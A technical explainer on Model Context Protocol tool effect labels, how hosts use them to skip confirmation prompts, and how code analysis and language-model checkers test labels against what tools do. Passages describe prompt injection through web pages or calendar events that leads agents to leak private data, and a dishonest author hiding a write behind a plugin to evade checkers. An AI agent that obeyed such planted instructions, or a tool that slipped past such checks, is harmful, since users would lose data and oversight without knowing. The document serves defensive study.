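# Checking the effects that tool authors declare against what their code does

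## Effect labels on agent tools and the trust they need

An effect label is a statement by a software tool's author about what the tool does to the world, such as whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, or whether running it twice does more than running it once. These labels matter most for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, functions that do things like search files or send email. For every call, the application around the agent has to let it run or stop and ask a person, and an effect label gives it a simple way to choose. But the label is unverified, and a tool works the same even if its author mislabeled it, by mistake or on purpose.

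Agents' tools commonly carry these labels through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects language models to outside data and programs. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, MCP offers one shared interface in place of a separate integration for every tool. Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code all support it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application that runs the agent and decides whether a tool call goes ahead or needs a person's approval. MCP's documents often use "client" for the component inside the host that exchanges messages with a server, so a rule for clients is in practice a rule for hosts. A registry is a catalogue from which hosts or users obtain servers, and a directory is a catalogue whose operators review entries before listing them. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry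 Contains*, counted 16,548 servers in the official MCP registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. Publishers supply the registry's details about their own servers.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a person asks an agent to clean up old files. The person or an administrator has already found a file server in a registry and connected it to the host, and the registry plays no further part. The remaining steps follow Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification as revised on 28 July 2026. The host asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description, an argument format and any "annotations" the tool's author chose to add. Effect labels are among these annotations. The language model sees the list and proposes a call to a tool, say `delete_file`, with matching arguments. The host receives this proposed call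 before any of the tool's code runs. If the host allows the call, the server runs the code and returns a result, which the host passes to the model.

The host can ask a person to approve a tool call after the agent proposes it and before it runs. The specification recommends, with the keyword SHOULD, that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that the host show that person the arguments before sending them to the server. It does not require either. A tool may also need a confirmation or a missing detail from the user halfway through, as Model Context Protocol (2026) describes in the release post for the July revision. The server then answers the call with a request for input, the host puts the question to the user, and the host repeats the call with the answer attached. The server's author decides whether the server asks this question, so it protects against a confused agent but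 does little against a dishonest server.

Effect labels bear on the first of these moments. They arrive with the tool list, before anyone knows the arguments, so one label has to hold for every call the tool accepts. An example in the specification is `execute_sql`, a tool that takes a database query as its argument. The same label would cover a harmless query that counts rows and a harmful one that drops a table. The server can also change its list later, so a label that someone has checked may no longer be in force.

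### The four hints and their defaults

MCP has had four true-or-false fields for a tool's effects since its revision of 26 March 2025. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the type definitions of the official Python library, covers the July 2026 revision and contains their current wording. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to these fields.

| Field | What "true" means | Default | What a host should assume if the author leaves the field out |
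|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | The tool may change something |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates ("false" means that it only adds) | true | A change may destroy what was there before |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | A second call may do the thing a second time |
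| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities, as web search does and a memory tool does not | true | The tool may reach outside parties and bring back what they wrote |

Each field defaults to its pessimistic value. An author claims safety by setting `readOnlyHint` or `idempotentHint` to true, or by setting `destructiveHint` or `openWorldHint` to false. `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when the tool is not read-only, so the sixteen possible settings have only ten distinct meanings, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

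Some of the labels' wording is ambiguous, so two honest authors could label the same tool differently. In a March 2026 post on the official Model Context Protocol blog, the protocol's maintainers point out that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

The four fields also leave out much of what makes a tool risky. A tool that only searches the user's email is correctly labeled read-only, yet it gives the agent access to private data. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. When an agent has all three, an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or a message can get the agent to send out private data. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar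 event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. So even when a tool's label is correct, the host still has to check what else the user has connected.

### A hint or a contract

The people who designed these fields disagreed about how useful they were. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, agreed that the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but asked what a host could do with an untrusted flag. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by naming every field a hint, requiring hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and letting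 each host decide how much weight to give a hint based on the information it has about the server.

In practice this is close to Hosmer's position. According to a note in the type definitions, clients should never make tool-use decisions based on annotations from untrusted servers. By default, the host also assumes that a tool is dangerous. An untrusted author's label therefore doesn't change which calls run without a person, because admitting danger only repeats the default and the host may not act on a claim of safety. This makes the answer to Spahr-Summers's question fairly bleak, since a flag from an untrusted server is useful for little besides display.

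The flag is useful when it comes from a trusted server, so its value depends on how hosts decide which servers to trust. The maintainers reported in March 2026 that most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions. But a user who installs a server has decided that they want it, and may not have checked its labels.

The same post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce it. If a database tool has `readOnlyHint` set to true but its code deletes a row, the hint does not prevent the deletion. The deletion fails, whatever the label, if the tool connects through an account without write permission. GitHub's agentic-workflows setup also enforces its limits, by running the MCP server read-only and sending write operations through a separate job with its own permission controls. The Agentic AI Foundation cites this setup as an example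 of least privilege. The maintainers advise that any proposed field that is useful only if it is true should become a contract, in the authorization layer or the runtime. They add that hints work best when they stay useful even if some servers get them wrong.

Hosts most often use the hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. If a host skips the prompt for a tool marked read-only with `readOnlyHint`, the label helps only if it is true. `idempotentHint` has a similar problem, because the host must trust the tool author's claim that a retry is safe. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice, gets no acknowledgement, tries again and pays twice. The hint doesn't give the server a key for recognising the second attempt as a repeat of the first.

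Checking a label falls somewhere between the two. A label tested against the tool's code is still a hint, since nothing enforces it when the tool runs, but the host has a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on the author's honesty or care.

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026, with names such as `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. An interest group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic was forming to sort through them. One question on its agenda is whether servers should evaluate some annotations at run time, which might help with a tool like `execute_sql` but would not help with an author who lies.

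### What authors declare today

Trofimov and Novikov measured how tool authors use the four fields. They took a full copy of the official registry on 27 July 2026, found 18,688 distinct servers, and requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 that had a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They called none of the tools, so the census shows what tool authors declare but not whether it is true.

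At least one field is present on 74.0% of the tools, and all four are present on 61.7%. Much of this uptake comes from a single publisher, `pipeworx-io`, which accounts for 1,274 of the responding servers and 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and fills in all four fields on every tool. Without this publisher, the shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3%.

These are servers that answer over the network. Afsar looked at the other kind, which users install and run on their own machines, by drawing 400 at random from the registry's entries on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. He tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 started. They offered 2,766 tools, and 1,626 of those, or 58.8%, had no labels at all. The same instrument gave 41.5% on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so studies of well-known servers make labelling look more common than it is.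 (The comparable figure in the census is 26.0%, or 47.2% without the big publisher. The two populations differ, and neither figure stands for MCP as a whole.)

Afsar also found that, of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. He accepts that some servers may label only some of their tools, since his sample is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5% and an earlier run found four servers that did this. Still, the pattern suggests that developers often decide about labels once per server, perhaps when they choose a framework, rather than tool by tool.

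Software makes that easy. Materialize's *READ_ONLY_ANNOTATIONS* is a single constant in the database company's code, and it marks all of the MCP tools it covers as read-only, non-destructive and idempotent. This may be perfectly accurate. If every one of those tools only reads, the constant is right about each. The difficulty is how little an outsider learns from seeing it. A label is evidence about a tool only to the extent that the author would have written something else had the tool been different. In terms of probability:

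odds that the tool is read-only, given the label = odds beforehand × P(label "read-only" | tool only reads) ÷ P(label "read-only" | tool writes)

If an author labels each tool by hand and is right nine times in ten, whether or not the tool is read-only, a "read-only" label is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as likely on a read-only tool as on any other. Seeing the label then raises even odds that the tool is read-only to nine to one. If a template stamps "read-only" on every tool, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

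The census includes a likely large-scale example of this. The most common combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when `pipeworx-io` is excluded. By subtraction, that publisher has put it on about four in five of its tools, and Trofimov and Novikov call it the publisher's template. They don't infer any author's intentions from the values, and conclude that the presence of a field is weak evidence that anyone chose it. A directory that requires labels could raise the presence figures without making them more informative.

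Some labelling is more varied. Among servers that offer several tools and emit at least one field, 76.7% use more than one combination of values, although the median server gives its most common combination to 79.4% of its tools. Some developers generate labels from a finer declaration. At StackOne, a vendor of connectors for agents, each action declares an effect such as read, write or delete, and a rule derives the hints from it. These labels vary with the tool, but their accuracy depends on the rule. StackOne's rule labels a "write" action non-destructive, which in MCP means that the tool only adds. That suits an action that creates a ticket, but an action that overwrites an existing ticket would get the same label if its developer declared it as a write and didn't use StackOne's manual override.

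### Why the harmful labels are the ones that claim safety

MCP's defaults are pessimistic, so the errors most worth finding are under-declarations, where a tool does more than its label states. If an author declares nothing, a host that follows MCP's rules will treat the tool as dangerous. The resulting confirmation prompts can be tiresome, and the maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard them as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. Over-declaration, where the label states more than the tool does, causes the same problem. Under-declaration is worse because it can remove the prompt from a call that needs one, and an author can under-declare only by changing a field from its default.

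Authors label their tools safe far more often than they label them destructive. In the census, 52.8% of tools have `readOnlyHint` set to true alongside a `destructiveHint`, which has no meaning for a read-only tool (the match with the earlier 52.8% is a coincidence). Another 12.9% have a `destructiveHint` that does apply. It declares a destructive operation in 3.1% of all tools and harmless additions in 9.8%. About twenty tools are therefore labelled safe for each one labelled destructive, or about eleven without `pipeworx-io`. Many of the safe labels must be true, since many tools only look things up, but a host cannot tell which ones from the labels alone.

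The defaults for unlabelled tools leave gaps in protection. According to the maintainers, hosts vary in how strictly they honour the defaults. Some frameworks also reverse them. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, part of a tool collection from a Harvard laboratory, sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false by default, with database queries as the stated reason. If a developer using that framework adds a tool that writes data but forgets to label it, the framework marks it as read-only and non-destructive. A host can't distinguish these values from labels the developer chose, so a checker has to test them like any other read-only label.

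## Testing one label against one tool's code

A checker can test a label only after someone has decided what would make it false. This decision takes more work than it sounds because the four hints are short and written for tool authors. One label covers every call, so each claim of safety means that no call to the tool, with any arguments and any data, does X. One call that does X is enough to disprove the claim, but harmless calls can't prove it, however many the checker runs.

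Suppose an accounting server offers `find_invoice`, an invented tool that looks up a customer's invoices and shows the totals in a currency of the user's choice. Its author has set `readOnlyHint` to true and `openWorldHint` to false and has left out the other two fields. In outline, the code is:

```python
def find_invoice(customer, currency):
    invoices = db.query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?", customer)
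    db.execute("INSERT INTO recent_searches VALUES (?, now())", customer)
    rate = rates_service.get(currency)
    return convert(invoices, rate)
```

The code reads the invoices, saves the search so that the application can offer it again later, and requests today's exchange rate from an outside company. An honest author could easily think of all this as a lookup and label it that way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a very similar example in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. The author describes a tool as a weather query, but the code also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. They note that the developer may have had harmless reasons, such as personalization.

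### What each claim of safety forbids

A tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true "does not modify its environment", according to Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the Python type definitions generated from the July 2026 specification. The file doesn't define "environment", and almost every program changes something. Servers log each request, cache recent results and keep usage counts. If a log line counted as a change, almost no tool would be read-only and the hint would be useless. But similar bookkeeping sometimes matters. A "last viewed" field can change what a colleague sees, a mail tool that fetches a message may mark it as read, and a usage counter may use up part of a paid quota.

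One way to decide which small changes count is to ask what the hint is for. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol pair each hint with something a host might do because of it, and for `readOnlyHint` that is skipping the confirmation dialog. So a small change should count if a person who saw the dialog might reasonably have refused because of it. Few people would refuse over a log line that only the server's operator reads, but someone might not want a search for a particular customer saved where the rest of the office can see it. A program can't apply that test directly, but it can approximate it, for example by counting any change that lasts after the call ends and that a user or another tool can later observe. Under this rule the log line and a purely internal cache don't count, and the "last viewed" field and the recent-searches table do. Other rules are defensible, so a registry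 that adopts this one should publish it so that authors know what they are claiming.

Setting `destructiveHint` to false declares that a tool "performs only additive updates". Replacing an old phone number with a new one isn't additive, so on a literal reading an update tool has to leave this hint at true. Vendors disagree. The MCP toolkit for the web framework Nuxt suggests `destructiveHint: false` for a typical update tool, and StackOne's rule gives the same value to every "write" action. But *Tool Annotations*, from the sales-software company Outreach, explains the value true as "may modify or destroy data", which would cover any update.

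Sending an email deletes nothing and adds one message to someone's inbox, so a literal reader can label it non-destructive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, drew 366 tools from servers in the official registry and had language models classify them by reading their code. Their coding guide counts sending, publishing and paying as destructive, along with deleting and overwriting, because all of these are hard to undo. A non-destructive label can therefore mean either that existing data survives or, under the coding guide, that someone could undo the tool's effects.

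With `idempotentHint` set to true, repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment. Let f be the change that one call, with fixed arguments, makes to the state of the world s. The claim is then:

f(f(s)) = f(s), for every state s

Deleting a file is idempotent because a second call finds nothing to delete. That call may return an error, but idempotence here concerns the environment, not the returned value. Adding one to a counter is not idempotent. Trofimov and Novikov use these two operations to show that such properties can't be ranked on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. The counter is easy to set back, but a host can safely repeat only the deletion.

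The wording leaves it unclear whether a new "last modified" time counts as an additional effect. The formula also assumes that the first call finished, but hosts need the hint for retrying failed calls, which may have stopped halfway. For example, a tool might create an invoice and then record the request number used to detect duplicates. Two completed calls create only one invoice, as the formula requires. But if the tool crashes between the two steps, a retry creates a second invoice. A checker that tests only completed calls would pass this tool, and a host that relied on the result could bill a customer twice.

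Setting `openWorldHint` to false means that a tool's "domain of interaction is closed". Most tools fall between the definition's two examples, web search (open) and a memory tool (closed). Outreach marks all its tools open-world because they reach its own backend. Nuxt describes a closed-world tool as one that works only on local or internal data, which a company could take to include its own backend. Two vendors could therefore follow written guidance and still label the same kind of database lookup differently.

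The checker has to set a boundary before it analyses anything. One reasonable choice is the set of machines and accounts that the server's operator controls, which leaves the exchange-rate company outside. The maintainers recommend treating anything outside a tool's boundary as a possible source of untrusted content, and on that reading the tool is open-world. An author could object in good faith that the tool sends out only a currency code and gets back only a number, which is a long way from searching the web. But the operator doesn't control the reply, and a field that should hold a number can hold text if the code doesn't check it.

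### The subset rule

Once the four claims have definite meanings, a checker can compare a label with the code by comparing two sets of effects. The declared effects, D, are those that the label permits. The actual effects, A, are all those that at least one call can have. A label is sound when every actual effect is also a declared one:

A ⊆ D

Shi and colleagues use the same rule for tool descriptions written in ordinary language. They call a description inconsistent with the code if the code has effects that the description doesn't disclose. They are stricter about what a tool is for, requiring the description and the code to match in both directions. This difference seems right, because a description that lists a missing feature can lead a model to pick the wrong tool, whereas one that lists an effect the tool never has mostly makes people more careful than they need to be.

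The rule fails only when the author under-declares, meaning that A contains something D doesn't. If D contains something A doesn't, the author has over-declared, and the label may still be sound. An author can do both in one label. For example, an author might mark a tool destructive and closed-world when its code only adds records and emails each one to a supplier. The author has then over-declared destruction and left out the email.

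Under-declaration is the mismatch that endangers the user. VS Code, a coding application, normally prompts before MCP calls but skips the prompt for tools marked read-only, so `find_invoice` would save the search there without giving the user a chance to object. Yao and colleagues examined more serious effects by pairing 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications and working out which pairs would let a destructive call run without enforced human approval. After weighting the tools to represent the registry, they found that 60.7% of pairs would do so under the applications' default settings. The share would fall to 5.4% if every application prompted for every tool without a read-only or non-destructive label.

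The remaining pairs involve tools whose authors declared them safe and whose servers don't ask for confirmation themselves. Some of these labels may be true by MCP's own wording, since an author who read the hint literally could have labelled an email tool non-destructive. However, the researchers' program for finding destructive tools missed many of them. Including those raises the share to at least 10.6% across a wider set of 41 applications and developer kits.

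Under the same policy, missing and pessimistic labels also lead to unnecessary prompts. For tools that the program wrongly flagged as destructive, the applications would prompt the user in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. Accurate labels would remove many of those prompts, and people who see fewer pointless prompts may read the rest more carefully.

### Confirmed, refuted or unresolved

No checker can list A directly, because a tool accepts far too many combinations of arguments and data to try them all. It can approach A from both sides. An over-approximating analysis reports every effect the code might have, including some it never has, so its list P contains all of A. Observed executions give a list O of effects that definitely happen, so A contains all of O. This is enough for three verdicts:

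- The label is confirmed if P ⊆ D. It permits everything the code might do, so it permits everything the code does.
- The label is refuted if O contains an effect that is not in D. The execution that produced the effect is the witness.
- The label is unresolved if the analysis reports a possible effect that the label doesn't permit, and nobody has shown that it really happens.

Some tools will always end up unresolved, however good the analysis, because no program can determine what every other program will do. Turing proved this for the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. An over-approximating analysis avoids this limit by reporting effects that the code may never have, which leaves some verdicts unresolved.

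For `find_invoice`, the analysis starts with a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. It traces calls from the tool's entry point to operations with known effects, such as database commands, file writes and network requests. Data-flow analysis then tracks the values that reach those operations, and the result often depends on this step. Suppose all the server's database commands pass through one shared function, `run_sql`. The call graph shows that both `find_invoice` and the tools that delete invoices reach `run_sql`. An analysis that ignores the text each tool passes in has to report that `find_invoice` might delete invoices. Tracking the text shows that `find_invoice` passes only one `SELECT` and one `INSERT`, which removes the false alarm. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), on data-flow risks in MCP servers, makes the related argument that vulnerabilities often emerge only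 along a tool's complete path, so checking dangerous operations one by one isn't enough.

Finding the entry point can be hard. In the Python library, a developer can mark a function as a tool with one line above it, or write a lower-level handler that receives the calls and selects the code to run. The TypeScript library offers a similar choice. *Unsafe by Flow* reports that Snyk Code, a commercial analysis product, recognises MCP entry points, but mainly those that follow simple patterns. If an analysis misses a tool, it reports nothing about it, and someone could mistake the empty report for a finding that the tool has no problems.

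Yao and colleagues tested their program on 40 repositories whose tools they had listed in full, and it flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools. It found another 134 without flagging them. It did not find the remaining 131, often because developers had registered them through framework wrappers or generated them from tables. The program looks for signs such as a destructive verb in a tool's name, so we shouldn't expect it to catch them all.

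*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes an auditing program that combines static analysis, which reads code, with dynamic analysis, which runs it in a sandbox. In one test, static analysis found nothing in seven JavaScript servers, but dynamic analysis flagged all seven, with an average risk score of 61.4 out of 100. The servers came from a curated vulnerability lab, so the test doesn't show how common such misses are, but it does show that a lack of static findings can be weak evidence that a server is safe.

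An empty report confirms a label only if the analysis over-approximates and its assumptions hold. For `find_invoice`, the result depends on having all the code and a correct description of what each library function does. A `SELECT` doesn't prove that the tool only reads, because in PostgreSQL it can call a stored function that writes. The analysed code must also be the code that runs. This is fairly easy to ensure for a package the user installs, but the operator of a remote server could publish one version and run another. A confirmed verdict should therefore include its assumptions and the exact version of the code, and it no longer applies when either changes.

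Showing that a label is false needs fewer assumptions than showing that it is true, but the counterexample must be something the tool can actually do. A write that runs only under a condition no call can meet doesn't refute a read-only label. The safest counterexample is a run that someone else can repeat, recorded with its arguments, the starting data and the change that followed.

### Why the hints need different evidence

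A read-only label is false if any call to the tool can write, even if the write is rare or the author didn't know about it. Similarly, once the checker has fixed the boundary of the tool's closed world, a closed-world label is false if the tool can connect to any party outside it. That boundary depends on how people deploy the tool. If the code takes its database address from a settings file, the same tool may be closed-world on one machine and open-world on another, so the checker can't verify the label from the code alone.

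Testing whether a tool is idempotent takes two runs. A checker can't tell from one `INSERT` whether a second identical call would insert again, because the code may look for an existing row first. The checker therefore calls the tool, records the state, repeats the call with the same arguments and compares the new state with the recorded one. If they differ, the tool isn't idempotent, provided that nothing else caused the difference. Background jobs and other users can change data between the two calls, so the test works best on an isolated copy. The recorded state also has to include messages that leave the system, or a tool that sends the same email twice will pass. Some tools give different results each time, especially those that call a language model. Trofimov and Novikov note that repeating such a call may produce a different effect instead of a duplicate, and that comparing replays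 is meaningful only if executions are predictable.

Analyzing a tool's code can sometimes confirm that the tool is idempotent without running it. If the tool only sets fields to values taken from its arguments, a second call with the same arguments sets them to the same values. Many idempotent tools would fail this simple test. For example, if a tool first checks for an earlier request, confirming idempotence requires working out what that check finds on the second call.

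Testing a non-destructive label depends on which of the two claims the registry has chosen. On the literal reading, a single deletion or overwrite disproves the label, so the test is as easy as the one for read-only. On the reading that matters more to users, the label is true if someone can recover what the call changed, and the tool's code often doesn't show whether they can. A deletion may go to a recycle bin, or the operator may keep nightly backups that don't appear in the code. Sometimes undoing an action in the system also leaves its effects outside the system in place. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a company that withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it.

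Yao and colleagues had two language models independently read each tool's code. For 89% of tools, the models agreed on whether the tool was destructive, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). For 95% of tools, they agreed on which confirmation step the server's code required, with a kappa of 0.93. Both questions required the same skill in reading code, so the models probably agreed less on the first because "destructive" is harder to define.

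Two human annotators then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure whether 56 of these were destructive, and they agreed with the models on 51. In the other five, the models had called something destructive that the humans judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The researchers estimate that applying the humans' judgement throughout would remove about 12% of the tools from the destructive group.

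A registry could avoid the judgement by reading "destructive" literally, but then renaming a project would be destructive and sending a payment would not, which is probably not what users want. The analysis would be more useful if it reported the effects it can establish, such as "overwrites the project's name" or "sends a payment", and the registry published a rule for which effects count as destructive.

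### The verdicts on `find_invoice`

The analysis of `find_invoice` infers three effects. The tool reads rows from the `invoices` table, adds a row with the customer's name and the time to `recent_searches`, and sends a currency code to the rate company, whose answer goes into the result. Under the conventions above (lasting and observable changes count, and the boundary is what the operator controls), the comparison comes out like this:

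| Hint | Author's value | Relevant inferred effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | true | Adds a row to `recent_searches` | Refuted |
| `openWorldHint` | false | Contacts the rate company | Refuted |
| `destructiveHint` | omitted, so true | Adds data but deletes and overwrites nothing | Confirmed, but over-declared |
| `idempotentHint` | omitted, so false | A second identical call adds a second row | Confirmed |

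One run is enough for both refutations. If the checker runs the tool on a copy of the database and asks for a customer's invoices in euros, the tool adds a row to `recent_searches` and sends a request to the rate company.

The code could not have contradicted the two omitted hints, because their default values forbid nothing. These hints also have no meaning for a tool declared read-only. But this tool saves search terms, so it is not read-only and the hints do apply, and the default marks it as a tool that may destroy data. The most accurate label would set `openWorldHint` to true and the other three hints to false.

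A registry also needs to confirm `destructiveHint: false` before suggesting it. Here the only write is an `INSERT`, so the label is literally true. If the application kept only the fifty most recent searches and deleted the oldest each time, the tool would literally be destructive, although few people would care about the lost row. A trigger, a rule in the database that runs when a row is added, could make the same deletion without appearing in the Python code.

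The read-only verdict also depends on the convention. A registry that exempted search histories would confirm the author's label, though the tool's behavior would be the same. The checker should therefore publish the list of effects along with its verdicts, so that a host with a stricter rule can apply its own. The list can also include details that the hints can't express. Data-flow analysis shows that the customer's name goes into the table and that only the currency code goes to the rate company. A later version could send customers' names to that outside company too without changing the correct value of any of the four hints.

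### The same write behind a plugin

Now suppose the developer moves the saving of searches into a plugin, a separate piece of code that the server loads while it runs. In place of the `INSERT`, the function now has:

```python
    for name in settings["search_plugins"]:
        load_plugin(name).after_search(customer)
```

Plugins have a legitimate use here, since they let one customer keep a search history and another leave it out. But the names of the plugins now come from a settings file that the checker may not have, and the code graph ends at `load_plugin`. An over-approximating analysis has to assume that the unknown code might do anything, including write to the database, so it can't confirm the read-only label. It can't refute the label either, because the `INSERT` is no longer in the code it has. With the plugin installed, the tool behaves as before, but the verdict on `readOnlyHint`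 has changed from refuted to unresolved. The verdict on `openWorldHint` is still refuted, because the request to the rate company is still visible in the code.

Running the tool may not reveal the write, because none will appear if the checker's test installation has no plugins, however many calls the checker makes. An analysis that skips calls it can't follow will find only the `SELECT` and the rate request, and will wrongly classify the tool as read-only. A dishonest author could exploit this, since moving one line into a plugin is easy and hides the evidence of the write.

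The developer can make the label testable again by supplying the plugins' code and a fixed list of the ones the server may load. The analysis then follows the calls into the plugin, finds the `INSERT` and refutes the label as before. The result holds only for that list and those versions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists loading code at run time as one way a server's behaviour can change without an update to its main package. In one of its scenarios, a server fetches its core code from an outside content delivery network. If a registry stored a fingerprint of only the main package, the fingerprint would still match after someone replaced the fetched code.

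The checker could also rule out some effects without seeing the plugin. If the server connects to the database through an account without write permission, no plugin can add a row through that connection. The plugin could still write to a file or send the customer's name over the network, so the read-only label would stay unresolved until the operator blocked those routes too.

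## Language models as checkers of tool descriptions

Analysing `find_invoice` required a list of operations with known effects and a way to follow the code to each of them. A language model can skip much of that preparation because it can read a tool's code next to what the author wrote about the tool and judge whether the two match, even if the code calls a library that nobody has catalogued. Researchers have mostly tried this on tool descriptions, the prose that tells an agent what a tool is for, and hardly at all on the four hints. But a description and a hint can be wrong for the same reason. If the author describes `find_invoice` as a lookup and the code also saves the search, the description leaves out the write that makes `readOnlyHint` false.

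Shi and colleagues built the most detailed of these checkers, DCIChecker, to find out how often descriptions and code disagree on real servers. (DCI stands for description-code inconsistency.)

### From source code to a verdict

DCIChecker first finds the tools in a server's source code. It recognises four ways that Python developers register a tool. In two of them, the developer puts a marker line above a function and either writes the description in the marker or omits it, in which case the library uses the function's docstring (the comment at its head). In the other two, the developer creates a `Tool` object that points to the function or passes the function to a method such as `add_tool`. For each tool, the program records the name, the argument format, the description and the entry function, which runs first when an agent calls the tool.

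None of these patterns match tools that developers generate from a table or register through their own wrapper. The program that Yao and colleagues tested missed many tools for the same reason. Shi and colleagues checked the repositories where DCIChecker found nothing, and most of them offered no tools. That check can't identify servers where DCIChecker found only some of the tools, such as five out of ten.

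The program next gathers the code that the model will read. Starting from the entry function, it follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. About 85% of tools finish within two levels. Of the calls that leave the third level, only 4.7% lead to more of the project's own code, while 43.3% lead into external libraries, which the program doesn't open. If a library function writes to disk, the model has to infer that from the function's name or from what it learned in training.

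The program also lists calls that often have side effects, such as network requests, file deletions and shell commands, and includes their arguments when they are constants. It found 7,562 such calls in 4,479 tools. The list has no category for databases. It would probably include the request to the rate company in `find_invoice`, but the model would have to find the `INSERT` in the source.

DCIChecker then sends the description and the collected code to a language model twice. The published runs used a September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direct prompt casts the model as a specialist in finding consistent pairs and has it score how consistent this pair is. The reverse prompt casts it as a specialist in finding inconsistent pairs and has it look for any sign that the code departs from the description or goes beyond it. If the two answers agree, including on the kind of mismatch,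 DCIChecker accepts them. If they differ, it sends the model a third prompt with both explanations, and the model has to arbitrate between them.

All three prompts contain the same seven definitions. The examples here come from the researchers' running case, a tool that searches for files by name.

| Kind of mismatch | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed functionality | The description promises something the code can't do | The author promises a search of local and cloud files, and the code searches only local ones |
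| Undeclared functionality | The code does more of the job than described | The search also covers cloud storage |
| Misclaimed functionality | The code does a different job | The tool deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description sets no clear limit | "Process local files" |
| Resource overconsumption | The tool has a large hidden cost | It indexes the whole disk before searching |
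| State mutation | The tool makes a lasting change | It opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Data leakage | The tool sends sensitive data out | It uploads the search text to a remote server |

The direct prompt puts the tool's main job first, and `find_invoice` does return invoices, so the model would probably accept its description. Under the reverse prompt, the model would probably flag the saved search. The arbitrator would then have to decide whether this is a significant violation or, in the prompt's words, "a trivial nitpick". A registry has to make the same decision about small changes before it can test `readOnlyHint`. In DCIChecker, the model decides separately for each tool, with only general guidance, so two similar tools could get different answers.

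### What DCIChecker flagged

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 Python servers and extracted 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030, or 11.2%. The paper's headline figure of 9.93% is a share of all 19,200 tools, including those with no description to check. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool.

The flagged tools are concentrated on a small number of servers, with 183 servers that had three or more accounting for 60.3% of all cases. On servers with several flagged tools, about two-thirds of the cases are the server's most common kind of mismatch, which the researchers attribute to shared habits and templates. This fits Afsar's finding that developers label either every tool on a server or none. A reviewer who finds one bad description on a server therefore has good reason to read the rest.

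Overclaimed functionality is the most common kind, at 35.4% of cases. It mostly wastes the agent's time, because the agent picks a tool that can't do the job. Undeclared side effects (the last three rows of the table) make up 24.8% of cases, or roughly 473 tools, about 2.8% of those checked. These figures understate how many tools have them, because the researchers counted each case only once, under its main kind. In one example, a trading tool is described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submits orders directly. The researchers class this as both an overclaim and an undeclared change. An overclaim can therefore be dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. Another tool is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside company.

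### The same tool, asked about in two ways

The researchers also ran each prompt on its own, to see what the second prompt and the arbitration add. They used 400 real tools. Two researchers had compared each tool's description with its code by hand, and a third had settled disagreements. They found 197 mismatches and 203 matches. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are real mismatches, and recall is the share of real mismatches that the checker flags. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

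| Method | Tools flagged, of 400 | Real mismatches among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 97 | 93 | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse prompt only | 250 | 197 | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 200 | 192 | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The first two rows used the same model, code, descriptions and seven definitions. When asked to look for consistency, the model missed more than half of the mismatches, and when asked to look for inconsistency, it found all of them but raised 53 false alarms. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what the person asking seems to expect. The experiment can't show which words in the prompts matter, because the two prompts differ in the role they assign, their instructions and the direction of the score.

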